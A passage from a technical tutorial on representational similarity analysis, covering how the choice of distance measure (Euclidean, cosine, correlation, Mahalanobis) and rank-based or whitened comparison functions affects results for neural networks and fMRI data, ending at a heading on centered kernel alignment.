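This invariance is of little use in wide layers. C has an inverse only when there are more inputs than units. With fewer inputs, software can substitute a pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions in which the patterns do not vary, but then any N linearly independent patterns are all exactly √(2(N − 1)) apart. For 100 photographs and a 4,096-unit layer of AlexNet, all 4,950 distances in the RDM would normally be 14.07. This is an example of Kornblith and colleagues' objection to ignoring linear maps.

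The table collects these results. "Changes" means that the matrix generally changes, though particular patterns may escape.

| Inner function | Rotation | All activations × a | Each pattern × its own factor | Same number added to every unit | Any vector b added to every pattern | Invertible linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance | Same | × a | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
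| Squared Euclidean distance | Same | × a² | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Linear kernel | Same | × a² | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine distance | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Correlation distance | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Gaussian kernel, σ fixed | Same | Power a² | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Mahalanobis distance, C from the patterns, more inputs than units | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Same |

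For a network, the column on each pattern's own factor shows whether overall activation strength affects the distance. If a classifier's last step multiplies the pattern by fixed weights to get a score for each class, doubling the pattern doubles all the scores, so the same class wins but the network becomes more certain. Cosine and correlation distance discard this difference in strength, while Euclidean distance keeps it.

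The column on adding any vector covers a shared bias, the learned vector b that most layers add to every input's pattern. A following linear layer can compensate for it, since (x + b)W + c = xW + (bW + c), so two networks that differ only in how they split a constant between those two layers compute the same outputs. Their Euclidean RDMs at the first of the two layers are identical, but their cosine and correlation RDMs generally differ.

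Some architectures give a reason to prefer one function. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before each block of computation, which subtracts the pattern's mean across units and divides by its standard deviation. Correlation distance ignores the same two properties. Llama and Qwen models use a variant that divides by the pattern's root mean square without subtracting the mean, which matches cosine distance. Neither match is complete, because the network also multiplies each normalised unit by a learned gain, which neither distance takes into account. The network also carries the unnormalised pattern forward to later layers, where the pattern's length affects how much each new addition can change its direction.

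The choice between cosine and correlation can matter a lot in layers that set negative activations to zero. Suppose half of a wide layer's activations are zero and the rest follow the positive half of a bell curve. Two unrelated patterns then have a correlation near 0 but a cosine near 0.32, because both have a large positive mean.

### Two hard cases for correlation distance

The patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a mean of 1/3. Subtracting it gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), whose dot product is −1/3. Each has a squared length of 2/3, so the correlation is −0.5.

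One rotation turns these patterns into (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. They still have length one, are still at right angles, and are still √2 apart. But both now have a mean of zero, so their correlation equals their cosine, which is 0, and their correlation distance falls from 1.5 to 1.

A third input, (1, 0, 1), shows that this can change an RSA score. Before the rotation, its correlation distance is 0.5 from (1, 0, 0) and 2 from (0, 1, 0). If the rotation maps (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1)/√3, those distances become 0 and 1. The RDM entries change from 1.5, 0.5 and 2 to 1, 0 and 1, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets is 0.87. Three pairs are too few for a real analysis, but the score should be exactly 1 if the measure is unaffected by rotations.

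Subtracting the mean projects the points onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), the direction in which all units increase equally. Renumbering the units leaves that direction unchanged, but most rotations move the points relative to it. In the layer with half its activations at zero, a random rotation would raise the correlation between unrelated patterns from about 0 to about 0.32, because it would turn the shared mean into a shared pattern that varies across units, which subtracting the mean no longer removes.

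Sensitivity to rotation is not necessarily a fault, because individual axes matter to ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. Correlation distance is odd because it singles out one direction, the one corresponding to the average activation across units. In brain imaging, researchers often want to remove a region's average activation. In a network, this direction has a special role only where something like layer normalisation gives it one.

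Shifts are the other hard case. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1. Adding 5 to every unit gives (6, 7, 8) and (7, 9, 11), which still have a correlation of 1. Adding (5, 0, 0) to both original patterns gives (6, 2, 3) and (7, 4, 6), and the correlation drops to 0.89. Subtracting a pattern's mean removes a constant that all units share, but it can't remove a vector whose values differ between units.

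Klabunde and colleagues define a translation as adding any vector b. Their appendix on inner functions marks Pearson correlation as invariant to both rotations and translations. But their overview of complete measures marks RSA, which they describe with Pearson correlation as the inner function, as invariant to translations but not to rotations. The overview is right about rotations. Both are wrong about translations, at least under their definition, as the example with (5, 0, 0) shows.

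Their claim does hold when the same number is added to every unit. It also holds if the analyst first subtracts each unit's mean across all inputs, which removes any b before the correlation is computed. However, the distance between two inputs then depends on which other inputs are in the set. With only two inputs, the centred patterns are exact opposites and have a correlation of −1 whatever the network does.

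### A few very large units

The Mahalanobis distance is the only function in the table of invariances that protects against a unit with an unusual scale. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over units, and its average for two inputs drawn at random is twice the sum of the units' variances. Each unit's share of the average squared distance is therefore its share of the total variance. In a layer of 768 units, one unit with a standard deviation 28 times that of the others accounts for about half of the average squared distance.

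A single unit can dominate cosine similarity in a language model. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 units per layer, on text from Wikipedia. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per unit, so they could average each unit's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, one unit supplied more than 99% of the total. XLNet's final layer contains a unit with a mean activation of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

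A large mean in one unit may do little harm by itself. If the unit has nearly the same value for every token, it pushes all the cosines towards 1, but the differences between pairs still come from the other units. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test, in which they deleted the units that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

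| Model | One unit deleted | Three units deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, final layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, final layer | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, final layer | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, final layer | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 98.7% | 95.4% |

Deleting a few units hardly affects cosine similarities in Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed vector. In XLNet, the 767 units left after deleting one barely predict which pairs the full cosine ranks as similar. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

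Correlation distance is also affected by a constant added to one unit, because it subtracts each pattern's mean across units, not each unit's mean across patterns. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation of −1. Adding 100 to the first unit of both raises the correlation to above 0.999.

An RDM from such a layer may describe something trivial, because the dominant units in these models responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual units to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the units that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch between units' influence on the cosine and on predictions was milder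 in BERT.

Newer models vary widely in the size of their largest activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components (the directions of greatest variance) accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while it took hundreds in models without such activations.

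Some of these extremes occur on most inputs. Others, known as massive activations, occur only on particular tokens, typically the first. Massive activations can distort comparisons between sentences when each sentence is represented by the average of its tokens. If the first token has an activation of 8,000 on some unit and the other tokens have almost none, a ten-token sentence averages about 800 on that unit and a twenty-token sentence about 400. Euclidean distances between sentences would then mostly measure differences in length.

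Recent work suggests that large units have a function and are not just defects. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) traces units with extreme values in the last layer to the simple rule of constantly predicting common words. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for the answer and rebuilt the large activation inside it. Neither result means that these units should account for 99% of a similarity measure, but deleting them may discard something the network uses.

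Timkey and van Schijndel compared four remedies by checking how well the corrected similarities agreed with human ratings of word pairs.

- Standardising subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It worked best, with consistent gains everywhere except the early layers of BERT.
- Subtracting the means alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant units vary too much.
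- Subtracting the means and removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.
- Replacing each pattern's activations with their ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising.

Ranking activations within a pattern is different from using a rank correlation as the outer function, which ranks distances after a dominant unit has determined their order.

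Each remedy also changes the invariances. Standardised Euclidean distance is a Mahalanobis distance that keeps only the diagonal of C, so it is invariant to the scale of individual units but no longer to rotations. It also gives a unit that barely responds the same weight as one that responds strongly. Removing principal components and then using cosine or Euclidean distance keeps the invariance to rotation, but requires choosing how many components to remove.

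Current papers handle dominant directions in different ways. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) deleted the five units with the highest variance before comparing a language model's activations on clean and altered text. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, kept the full patterns for the main analysis and removed leading principal components as a check. Parra trained small models on simple English stories or on computer code, then used correlation distance to compare them with brain scans of people reading sentences. On one set of sentences, the story-trained models reached a Spearman correlation of 0.14, while no group of code-trained models exceeded 0.07. The story-trained models kept their lead after Parra removed the leading components, so a few dominant directions do not explain it. Reporting the result both ways seems better, because readers can see whether the conclusion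 depends on the correction.

A milder form of the problem remains even without extreme units. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) includes a test on object representations in which high-variance dimensions captured broad categories such as food and animals, and low-variance ones captured properties such as being fluffy or orange. The statistical power of RSA dropped sharply for the low-variance dimensions, so two networks could represent fluffiness differently and still get a high similarity score.

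### Why neuroscience moved away from correlation distance

Neuroscientists changed their preferred inner function mainly because of measurement noise. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) uses simulations and four fMRI datasets to compare correlation distance, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two conditions apart. The distances were much more reliable than classifier accuracy, and correcting for noise improved all the measures. The paper recommends a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance over classifier accuracy and correlation distance.

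Whitening is part of the correction. Some voxels are noisier than others, and neighbouring voxels share noise. Researchers therefore estimate the noise covariance C and transform the patterns so that the noise has equal variance in every voxel and is uncorrelated between voxels. The Euclidean distance between whitened patterns is the Mahalanobis distance between the original patterns, computed with C. It measures how easily two conditions can be told apart given the noise, so a difference along a noisy direction counts for less.

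Cross-validation corrects the upward bias that noise causes in measured distances. Suppose two conditions produce the same true pattern over 100 voxels, and each measurement adds independent noise with variance 1 to each voxel. The true squared distance is 0, but the measured one averages 200, because squaring makes every noise term positive. If all conditions had equal, independent noise, every squared distance would rise by the same amount on average, and their order would stay the same on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that unequal noise, or noise that some conditions share, raises some distances more than others and so gives the RDM structure that comes from the experiment's design.

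The remedy is to measure the difference between two conditions twice, in independent parts of the data A and B, and multiply the two estimates:

d² = (x − y)_A C⁻¹ (x − y)_Bᵀ.

The noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B, so their products average to zero, and so does the estimated distance between two identical conditions. Single estimates can be negative, and discarding those values would bring the bias back. *Representational models* calls this method the crossnobis estimator. The fMRI study *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* applies the formula to activity patterns for different fingers, with A and B from different sessions, so that only differences that persist between sessions add to the distance.

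Correlation distance has two further weaknesses, which come from its formula rather than the bias. First, it depends on any pattern that all conditions share, as in the (5, 0, 0) example. In fMRI, such a pattern can come from the choice of resting baseline, so *S1 represents multisensory contexts and somatotopic locations*, a study of touch, prefers the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. Second, correlation distance exaggerates differences between weak patterns. If a brain region does not respond to two stimuli, their patterns contain only noise. Unrelated noise patterns have a correlation near 0, so their distance is near 1, which looks like a real separation.

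In a network with exact activations, the noise covariance is zero and has no inverse, so whitening by the noise is impossible. Analysts can use the covariance of the patterns instead, but this scales distances by the variation among patterns rather than by noise. In wide layers it may also make all the distances equal, as in the earlier example where every distance was 14.07. Cross-validation has no effect because both measurements of a difference are identical, so without whitening the formula returns the ordinary squared Euclidean distance.

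The objections to correlation distance that come from its formula still apply. A bias vector or a large unit with a steady value can act as a shared pattern. Weak patterns are also a problem, even without noise. The patterns (0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0) are 0.014 apart in Euclidean distance but have a correlation distance of 1.5, the same as if the activations were a thousand times larger. The difference might barely affect the output of a later layer that does not normalise its input.

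Noise can also come from the choice of conditions. If each condition is the average pattern for a category of pictures, estimated from a sample, the estimate differs from the true average by chance. Its variance is the variance within the category divided by the number of pictures, so a category with 10 pictures lies further from all the others, on average, than it would with 100. Splitting each category's pictures into two independent halves, computing the difference between category averages in each half, and multiplying the two differences removes this bias, as it does in fMRI. The same holds for networks with random components left on during recording.

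### Choosing the measure by what it predicts

Reliability alone isn't enough to choose a measure, because a measure can give consistent results and still describe a difference that the brain does not use. A team of cognitive scientists therefore tested which measure best predicted how often a classifier would confuse brain activity patterns. They reasoned that if two stimuli produce similar patterns, the classifier should often mistake one for the other.

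The study used two published fMRI datasets. In one, 20 people categorised 16 simple shapes that varied in colour, form, size and position. In the other, 14 people judged the sizes of objects in 54 photographs. For each of 12 brain regions, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish each pair of stimuli using the region's activity. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the classifiers' accuracies and the distances from each candidate measure.

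Pearson correlation was not the best measure for either dataset. For the shapes, Euclidean distance and closely related measures did best, and even cosine and the plain dot product did better than Pearson. For the photographs, a Mahalanobis distance with a stabilised estimate of the covariance did best.

Within each dataset, the ranking of the measures was almost the same from region to region, with an average correlation of 0.95 for the shapes and 0.96 for the photographs. Between the two datasets, the average correlation was −0.27, so measures that worked well for one tended to work badly for the other. These results don't support a single best measure for the brain. The team suggested that Euclidean distance suits shapes built from a few independent features, while Mahalanobis distance suits photographs because it accounts for features that vary together. But the tasks also differed, and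 two datasets aren't enough to tell whether the pictures or the tasks explain the result.

The method also uses the classifier as its standard, so the best measure might differ with another kind of classifier. As a check, the team tested which measures placed a picture closer to one of similar shape than to one of a different shape, using combinations left out of the first comparison. Across 14 measures, those that had predicted the classifier's accuracy for the photographs tended to do well here too, with a correlation of 0.63.

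The best-performing distances do not carry over to artificial networks, because they depend partly on fMRI noise and on how voxels pool the activity of many cells. A researcher can still use the same approach by recording which inputs a network confuses, or by changing a pattern's length directly and observing whether the output changes. The researcher can then choose an inner function that keeps the differences the network responds to.

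## The outer function and why it is usually a rank correlation

The outer function is most often Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) used it to compare networks trained on different visual tasks with one another. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) applied it to cosine distances to compare image captions and image features with brain activity.

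Some researchers don't use a rank correlation. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) used Pearson's correlation to compare how people and AI models rate the emotions that videos evoke.

Papers don't always give a good reason for the choice. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* gives scale invariance as its reason for preferring Spearman's correlation to Pearson's, but both are scale invariant. If every distance in one network doubles, neither score changes. The two correlations differ in how they respond to nonlinear changes.

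### What each function assumes

Call the two networks' lists of distances p and q. Each has n entries, and their means are p̄ and q̄.

| Outer function | Formula | The score is 1 when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | Σ p_k q_k / √(Σ p_k² · Σ q_k²) | q = ap, with a > 0 |
| Pearson | Σ (p_k − p̄)(q_k − q̄) / √(Σ (p_k − p̄)² · Σ (q_k − q̄)²) | q = ap + b, with a > 0 |
| Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation of the ranks of p and q | p and q have the same order |
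| Kendall's tau-a | (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2] | p and q have the same order, without ties |

In the last row, C is the number of pairs of entries that have the same order in p and q, and D is the number that have opposite orders. If neither list has ties, Spearman's rho simplifies to 1 − 6 Σ d_k² / (n³ − n), where d_k is the difference between the two ranks of entry k.

The table runs from the strongest assumption to the weakest, as does *Comparing RDMs*, a guide to the Python RSA package rsatoolbox. The guide mentions an even stricter option, computing a plain distance between the two lists, but rules it out in nearly all cases because nobody can predict the exact size of measured distances.

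Comparing the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with an altered copy shows how sensitive each outer function is to the alteration.

| Alteration | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply each distance by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 10 to each distance | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Square each distance | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Raise 2 to the power of each distance | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation assumes a straight line, but it doesn't collapse when the line bends a little.

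Cosine differs from Pearson's correlation in treating zero as meaningful. In brain recordings this is often a mistake, because noise inflates the measured distances. Pearson's correlation removes this bias if it is the same for every pair of conditions. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated a case where it is not. They generated recordings of four conditions that contained only noise, with a slight correlation (0.15) between the noise in neighbouring conditions. When they compared two category models, Pearson's correlation favoured the same one in about 77% of simulations. When they instead used cosine with cross-validated distances, which have a meaningful zero, cosine favoured each model half the time.

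In a network with exact activations, zero is meaningful without any correction, because a Euclidean distance of 0 means that the layer responds identically to both inputs. Cosine can then detect differences in the ratio between distances that a correlation misses. Suppose two networks both sort four inputs into two categories of two. Distances within and between categories are 1 and 2 in the first network, and 1 and 10 in the second. The second network separates the categories much more sharply, but Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both 1, because each list of distances is a linear function of the other, while the cosine is 0.96. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated brain data from two models that differed only in this ratio, and Pearson's correlation identified the right model no more often than chance.

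A cosine of 0.96 looks like near-perfect agreement, but scores this high are easy to get. In the earlier example with four inputs, a network with no structure, which placed all four equally far apart, would score 0.96 with network A. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest using the score of such a structureless model as the baseline for the cosine measure they propose. Anyone who reports a cosine between RDMs should probably do the same.

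### The argument from measurement

Nili and colleagues recommend comparing ranks because fMRI may respond to neural activity in a nonlinear way. For a model to predict distances that are linearly related to the measured ones, it would have to describe the scanner as well as the brain. They therefore prefer to assume that a model predicts "merely the rank order of the dissimilarities".

Even in neuroscience, a rank correlation protects against a distortion only if the distortion preserves the order of the distances, and a scanner can distort some distances more than others. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the example of voxels, which average over many cells and so exaggerate differences in a region's overall activity. Two stimuli that differ mainly in how much total activity they evoke will look too far apart compared with two that differ in which cells they activate.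 This can change the order of the distances, which a rank correlation can't correct.

The argument from measurement does not apply to comparisons between two artificial networks. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend rank correlations for models that predict only the order of the distances, but they list artificial network activations as a source of quantitative predictions. By that standard, a comparison of two networks could use the sizes of the distances as well as their order.

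There are still reasons to use ranks. No known law implies that two networks that do the same job should have proportional distances. A network might push apart inputs that it already separates well, which stretches its largest distances without changing their order, and many researchers would not want to count this as a difference. The scale of the inner function is also often arbitrary. For example, nothing about a network determines whether to use Euclidean or squared Euclidean distance, and a rank correlation is the same for both.

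Using ranks also seems to sacrifice little statistical power, at least with noisy data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulated fMRI recordings from the layers of AlexNet, with 10 subjects and 40 pictures, and measured how well different outer functions could tell the layers apart. Rank correlations did at least as well as Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which was surprising because ranks discard information. But the simulated recordings contained measurement noise, so the result does not show whether ranks lose power when the activations are exact.

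### Why squaring the distances changes nothing

If f is a strictly increasing function, then f(s) < f(t) whenever s < t. Applying f to every entry of p therefore preserves the order of the entries, and equal entries stay equal, so every entry keeps its rank. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations depend only on this ordering, so they don't change either. The same proof works if the analyst also applies a different strictly increasing function to q.

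Distances are never negative, so squaring them preserves their order. Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance therefore always give the same rank correlation.

Cosine and Euclidean distance also give the same rank correlation if every row has length one, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance. Correlation distance gives the same rank correlation as Euclidean distance if the analyst first subtracts each row's mean and then scales the row to length one.

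The Gaussian kernel falls as Euclidean distance rises, so applying it in both networks reverses the order of both lists and leaves their rank correlation unchanged. The width σ does not affect the score unless it is so small that many entries round to zero. Reversing only one list flips the sign, so if an analyst accidentally compares similarities in one network with distances in the other, strong agreement will appear as a strong negative correlation.

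Networks A and B from the example with four inputs show the difference in practice.

| Inner function | Outer: cosine | Outer: Pearson | Outer: Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The Pearson correlation went from −0.01 to 0.18 because of a decision that few papers would bother to justify.

The equivalence doesn't hold for distances that order the pairs differently, such as cosine and Euclidean distance on rows with unequal norms. A rank correlation makes the scale of a distance irrelevant, but the analyst still has to decide which differences between patterns the distance should measure.

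### What the ranks discard

Ranking replaces each distance with its place in the order, so the gap between two neighbouring distances is always 1, however large or small it was. This can make a negligible difference look important. Consider two networks with these distances for the same six pairs:

p = (1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04, 5.00)

q = (1.04, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01, 1.00, 5.00)

Both networks place five pairs at about the same distance and one pair much further apart. No distance differs by more than 0.04 between the networks. The Pearson correlation is 0.9998, but the Spearman correlation is −0.14 because the five similar distances are in opposite orders in the two networks.

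Pearson's correlation is high here only because of the sixth pair and would be −1 without it, so it isn't clearly the better choice. Ranks limit the influence of a single extreme distance, which is an advantage in layers where a few inputs produce very large activations. However, they also give full weight to differences among nearly equal distances.

Near-equal distances are common in networks that sort inputs into classes. For example, suppose two networks both perfectly separate 100 pictures into 10 classes of 10. In each network, the 450 distances within classes are about 1 and the 4,500 distances between classes are about 2, with small variations (a standard deviation of 0.05) that are unrelated between the two networks. The Pearson correlation between the two networks' distances is about 0.97, while the Spearman correlation is about 0.25.

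Spearman's correlation is so low because 4,500 of the 4,950 entries belong to the upper group, and the order inside that group is arbitrary. In general, if a share s of the pairs lies in the lower group and the order within each group is unrelated between the two matrices, Spearman's correlation is about 3s(1 − s). With two classes of 50 pictures, s is close to one half and the correlation is about 0.75. The same kind of agreement can therefore score 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the number of classes.

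Which score is right depends on the question. A correlation of 0.25 is badly misleading if a researcher wants to know whether two classifiers form the same classes. But 0.97 is misleading about finer relations, such as whether cats are closer to dogs than to lorries, because the classifiers in this example don't agree about those at all. Reporting both correlations would show that the classifiers agree about the classes but not about the finer relations. So would computing the correlation separately within and between classes, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for animate and inanimate objects.

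### Ties

A rank correlation needs a rule for equal distances. Exact ties are rare when comparing two networks with real-valued activations, but they are common in hypothetical RDMs based only on input categories. Ordinary Spearman correlation, which averages the ranks of tied entries, unfairly favors models with many ties.

Suppose the measured distances for six pairs have the ranks 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 and 6. A detailed model predicts the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A category model predicts only that the first three distances are small and the last three are large, so its ranks, averaged over ties, are 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5.

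| Outer function | Detailed model | Category model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman's rho | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Rho-a | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The six distances form 15 pairs. Nine of these pair a small distance with a large one, and both models order all nine correctly. The detailed model orders four of the other six correctly and two incorrectly, while the category model makes no prediction for them. Random guessing would get three of the six right on average, so the detailed model captures slightly more of the data and should score higher.

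Tau-a gives this result directly. The detailed model has 13 comparisons right and 2 wrong, so it scores (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. The category model has 9 right and none wrong, so it scores 9/15 = 0.60. Tau-b differs only in its divisor, which shrinks when a list contains ties. For the category model, the divisor is √(15 × 9) = 11.6, so the score is 9/11.6 = 0.77.

Spearman's rho has the same problem. After centring, the products of the ranks add up to 14.5 for the detailed model and 13.5 for the category model. Rho then divides each sum by the spread of the ranks, which ties reduce. The divisor is 17.5 for the detailed model but only 15.4 for the category model, so the category model gets the higher rho.

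Rho-a fixes this by using the same divisor whether or not there are ties. If x and y are the ranks of the two lists, with tied entries sharing their average rank, then

rho-a = 12 Σ x_k y_k / (n³ − n) − 3(n + 1)/(n − 1).

For the category model, Σ x_k y_k is 87 and n is 6, so rho-a is 12 × 87/210 − 21/5 = 0.77. This equals the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. The model's two groups of three tied values can be ordered in 36 ways, which give correlations from 0.54 to 1. If there are no ties, rho-a is the same as ordinary rho.

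Nili and colleagues recommended tau-a in 2014 for comparing models that predict ties with models that make more detailed predictions. They also warned that Matlab's Kendall function computes tau-b. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* later proposed rho-a, which Maurice Kendall had described in 1948, mainly because it is faster to compute. Tau-a compares every pair of distances, which means more than 12 million comparisons for 100 inputs. Rho-a also simplifies the noise ceiling, which requires finding the RDM that agrees best with a group of RDMs. With rho-a, that RDM is the average of the group's ranks. With tau-a, finding it is equivalent to a voting problem with no known efficient solution. rsatoolbox now recommends rho-a and keeps tau-a for comparison with older results.

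With both corrected measures, a list that contains ties can't score 1, even against an identical list. The category model in the example separates small from large distances perfectly, so 0.77 is the highest rho-a it could get with any data that have no ties. The cosine distances in network A match those in network B for all six pairs, but two of the values occur twice, so rho-a is 0.94 and tau-a is 0.87. Ordinary Spearman correlation is easier to interpret when comparing two networks whose RDMs contain many exact ties, but the corrected measures are better for choosing between a coarse hypothesis and a detailed one.

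### Distances that share an input

The distances in an RDM are not independent, because each of the N inputs contributes to N − 1 of them. If a measurement error shifts the pattern for one of 100 pictures, it changes 99 distances. Cosine and the usual correlations ignore this dependence and treat the single error as 99 separate disagreements.

Suppose three conditions have the same true pattern, and their measured values on one channel are independent noise terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ with variance 1. The differences e₁ − e₂ and e₁ − e₃ each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share e₁, so their correlation is 0.5. Squared distances are sums of squared differences, and for normally distributed noise, squaring the differences squares their correlation. The estimates of two squared distances that share a condition therefore have a correlation of 0.25, while estimates that share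 no condition are uncorrelated.

Diedrichsen and colleagues put these values in a matrix V, with a row and a column for each distance. It has 1 on the diagonal, 0.25 where two distances share a condition and 0 elsewhere. (Unequal or correlated noise gives a different V.) *Whitening* uses the inverse of V to correct for the dependence. With p and q as column vectors, the whitened cosine is

pᵀV⁻¹q / √(pᵀV⁻¹p · qᵀV⁻¹q).

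The whitened Pearson correlation has the same form after subtracting each list's mean.

Multiplying by V⁻¹ gives less weight to patterns of differences that noise easily produces. The noisiest pattern is all distances rising or falling together. With 40 conditions, its variance is 40 times that of the most stable patterns. Another 39 patterns, in which particular conditions move away from or towards all the others, have 20 times the variance of the most stable ones. The remaining 740 patterns are the most stable and get the most weight. The imbalance grows with the number of conditions, so whitening matters more in large experiments, even though a larger share of pairs of distances then have no condition in common.

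Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whitening on simulated versions of three fMRI experiments, with 5 finger movements, 31 finger movements and 92 pictures. For each simulated dataset, they checked whether the outer function identified the model that had generated it. Whitening clearly improved accuracy in all three experiments, often bringing it close to the best that any method could achieve. They conclude that there is no reason to use ordinary Pearson correlation or cosine to compare RDMs. Whitened measures also did well in the AlexNet simulations in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, where they outperformed every rank correlation.

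That conclusion does not carry over directly to networks, because V describes measurement error and exact activations have none. Whitening is still justified if each condition is an average over a sample of inputs, because an unlucky sample shifts all of that condition's distances together. If each condition is a single input, whitening is only a choice to give less weight to the overall level of the distances and to inputs that lie far from everything else. That might be sensible for a layer where one strange input dominates the RDM, but not if the researcher wants to study that input. With squared Euclidean distances and this V, the whitened cosine is identical to linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), so many machine learning researchers already use it.

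Whitening corrects for shared inputs, but it also gives up the main advantage of ranks, which is that they ignore the scale of the distances. The formula for V applies to squared Euclidean or squared Mahalanobis distances, and taking their square roots changes the whitened score.

### Compressing the smallest and largest distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose changing the distances before the outer function compares them. They argue that the differences that matter most are those between near and far. If two patterns are already so far apart that later processing can always distinguish them, moving them even further apart achieves nothing. And differences among very small distances may be mostly noise. Their method, topological RSA, sets a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u and replaces each distance d as follows:

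- If d ≤ l, the new value is 0.
- If l < d < u, the new value is (d − l)/(u − l).
- If d ≥ u, the new value is 1.

If the lower threshold l is 0 and the upper threshold u is the largest distance, the transformation only changes the scale. If l and u are close together, the result is almost a table of zeros and ones that records which inputs are neighbours. The transformation is flat below l and above u, so it isn't strictly increasing, and the ties it creates can change a rank correlation. Its effect is almost the opposite of ranking, because it merges near-equal distances in the flat regions, while ranking spaces them evenly.

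Lin and Kriegeskorte first replaced the distances with their ranks and set the thresholds l and u as percentiles, to make them comparable across systems. Every transformed matrix then contains the same collection of values, so cosine, Pearson correlation and Euclidean distance between matrices all pick the same best match.

A test of the method used fMRI recordings of 24 people who looked at 62 pictures. The task was to identify each of eight brain regions in one person by finding the most similar average matrix from the other people. The best thresholds were at the 40th and 65th percentiles, but many other settings did about as well, including the ordinary RDM. Settings that kept only the closest neighbours did worse.

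They then did the same with artificial networks. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier from different random starting weights and tried to identify each layer of one copy from the layers of the others. With little added noise, matrices with values close to zero or one worked as well as those that kept most of the distance information. With more noise, keeping the full range of distances worked better, even though the method is meant to suppress noise.

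Lin and Kriegeskorte accept that their method did not beat ordinary RSA and don't recommend it as a general replacement. But their results suggest that much of the detail in an RDM is unnecessary for telling layers apart, since compressing roughly the smallest and largest thirds of the distances did little harm.

The right thresholds depend on the inputs, though. In the example with ten classes of ten pictures, the distances within classes are only the lowest 9% of the list. Placing both thresholds near the 9th percentile would make the two networks' matrices almost identical, which is correct if we care about the classes. The thresholds that worked best for the brain data would instead merge all the pairs within classes with about a third of the pairs between classes, largely erasing the class structure that the two networks share.

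## Centered kernel alignment and related measures in the same scheme

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its usual linear form, is a version of RSA, although many machine learning researchers who compare networks with it treat it as an alternative. Its inner function is squared Euclidean distance, and its outer function is a cosine computed after an extra centring step.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made CKA popular for comparing networks. They started from the idea behind RSA and cited the neuroscience papers it came from. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, suggests that many people see the two methods as distinct because separate communities use them and rarely cite each other.

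### From distances to CKA

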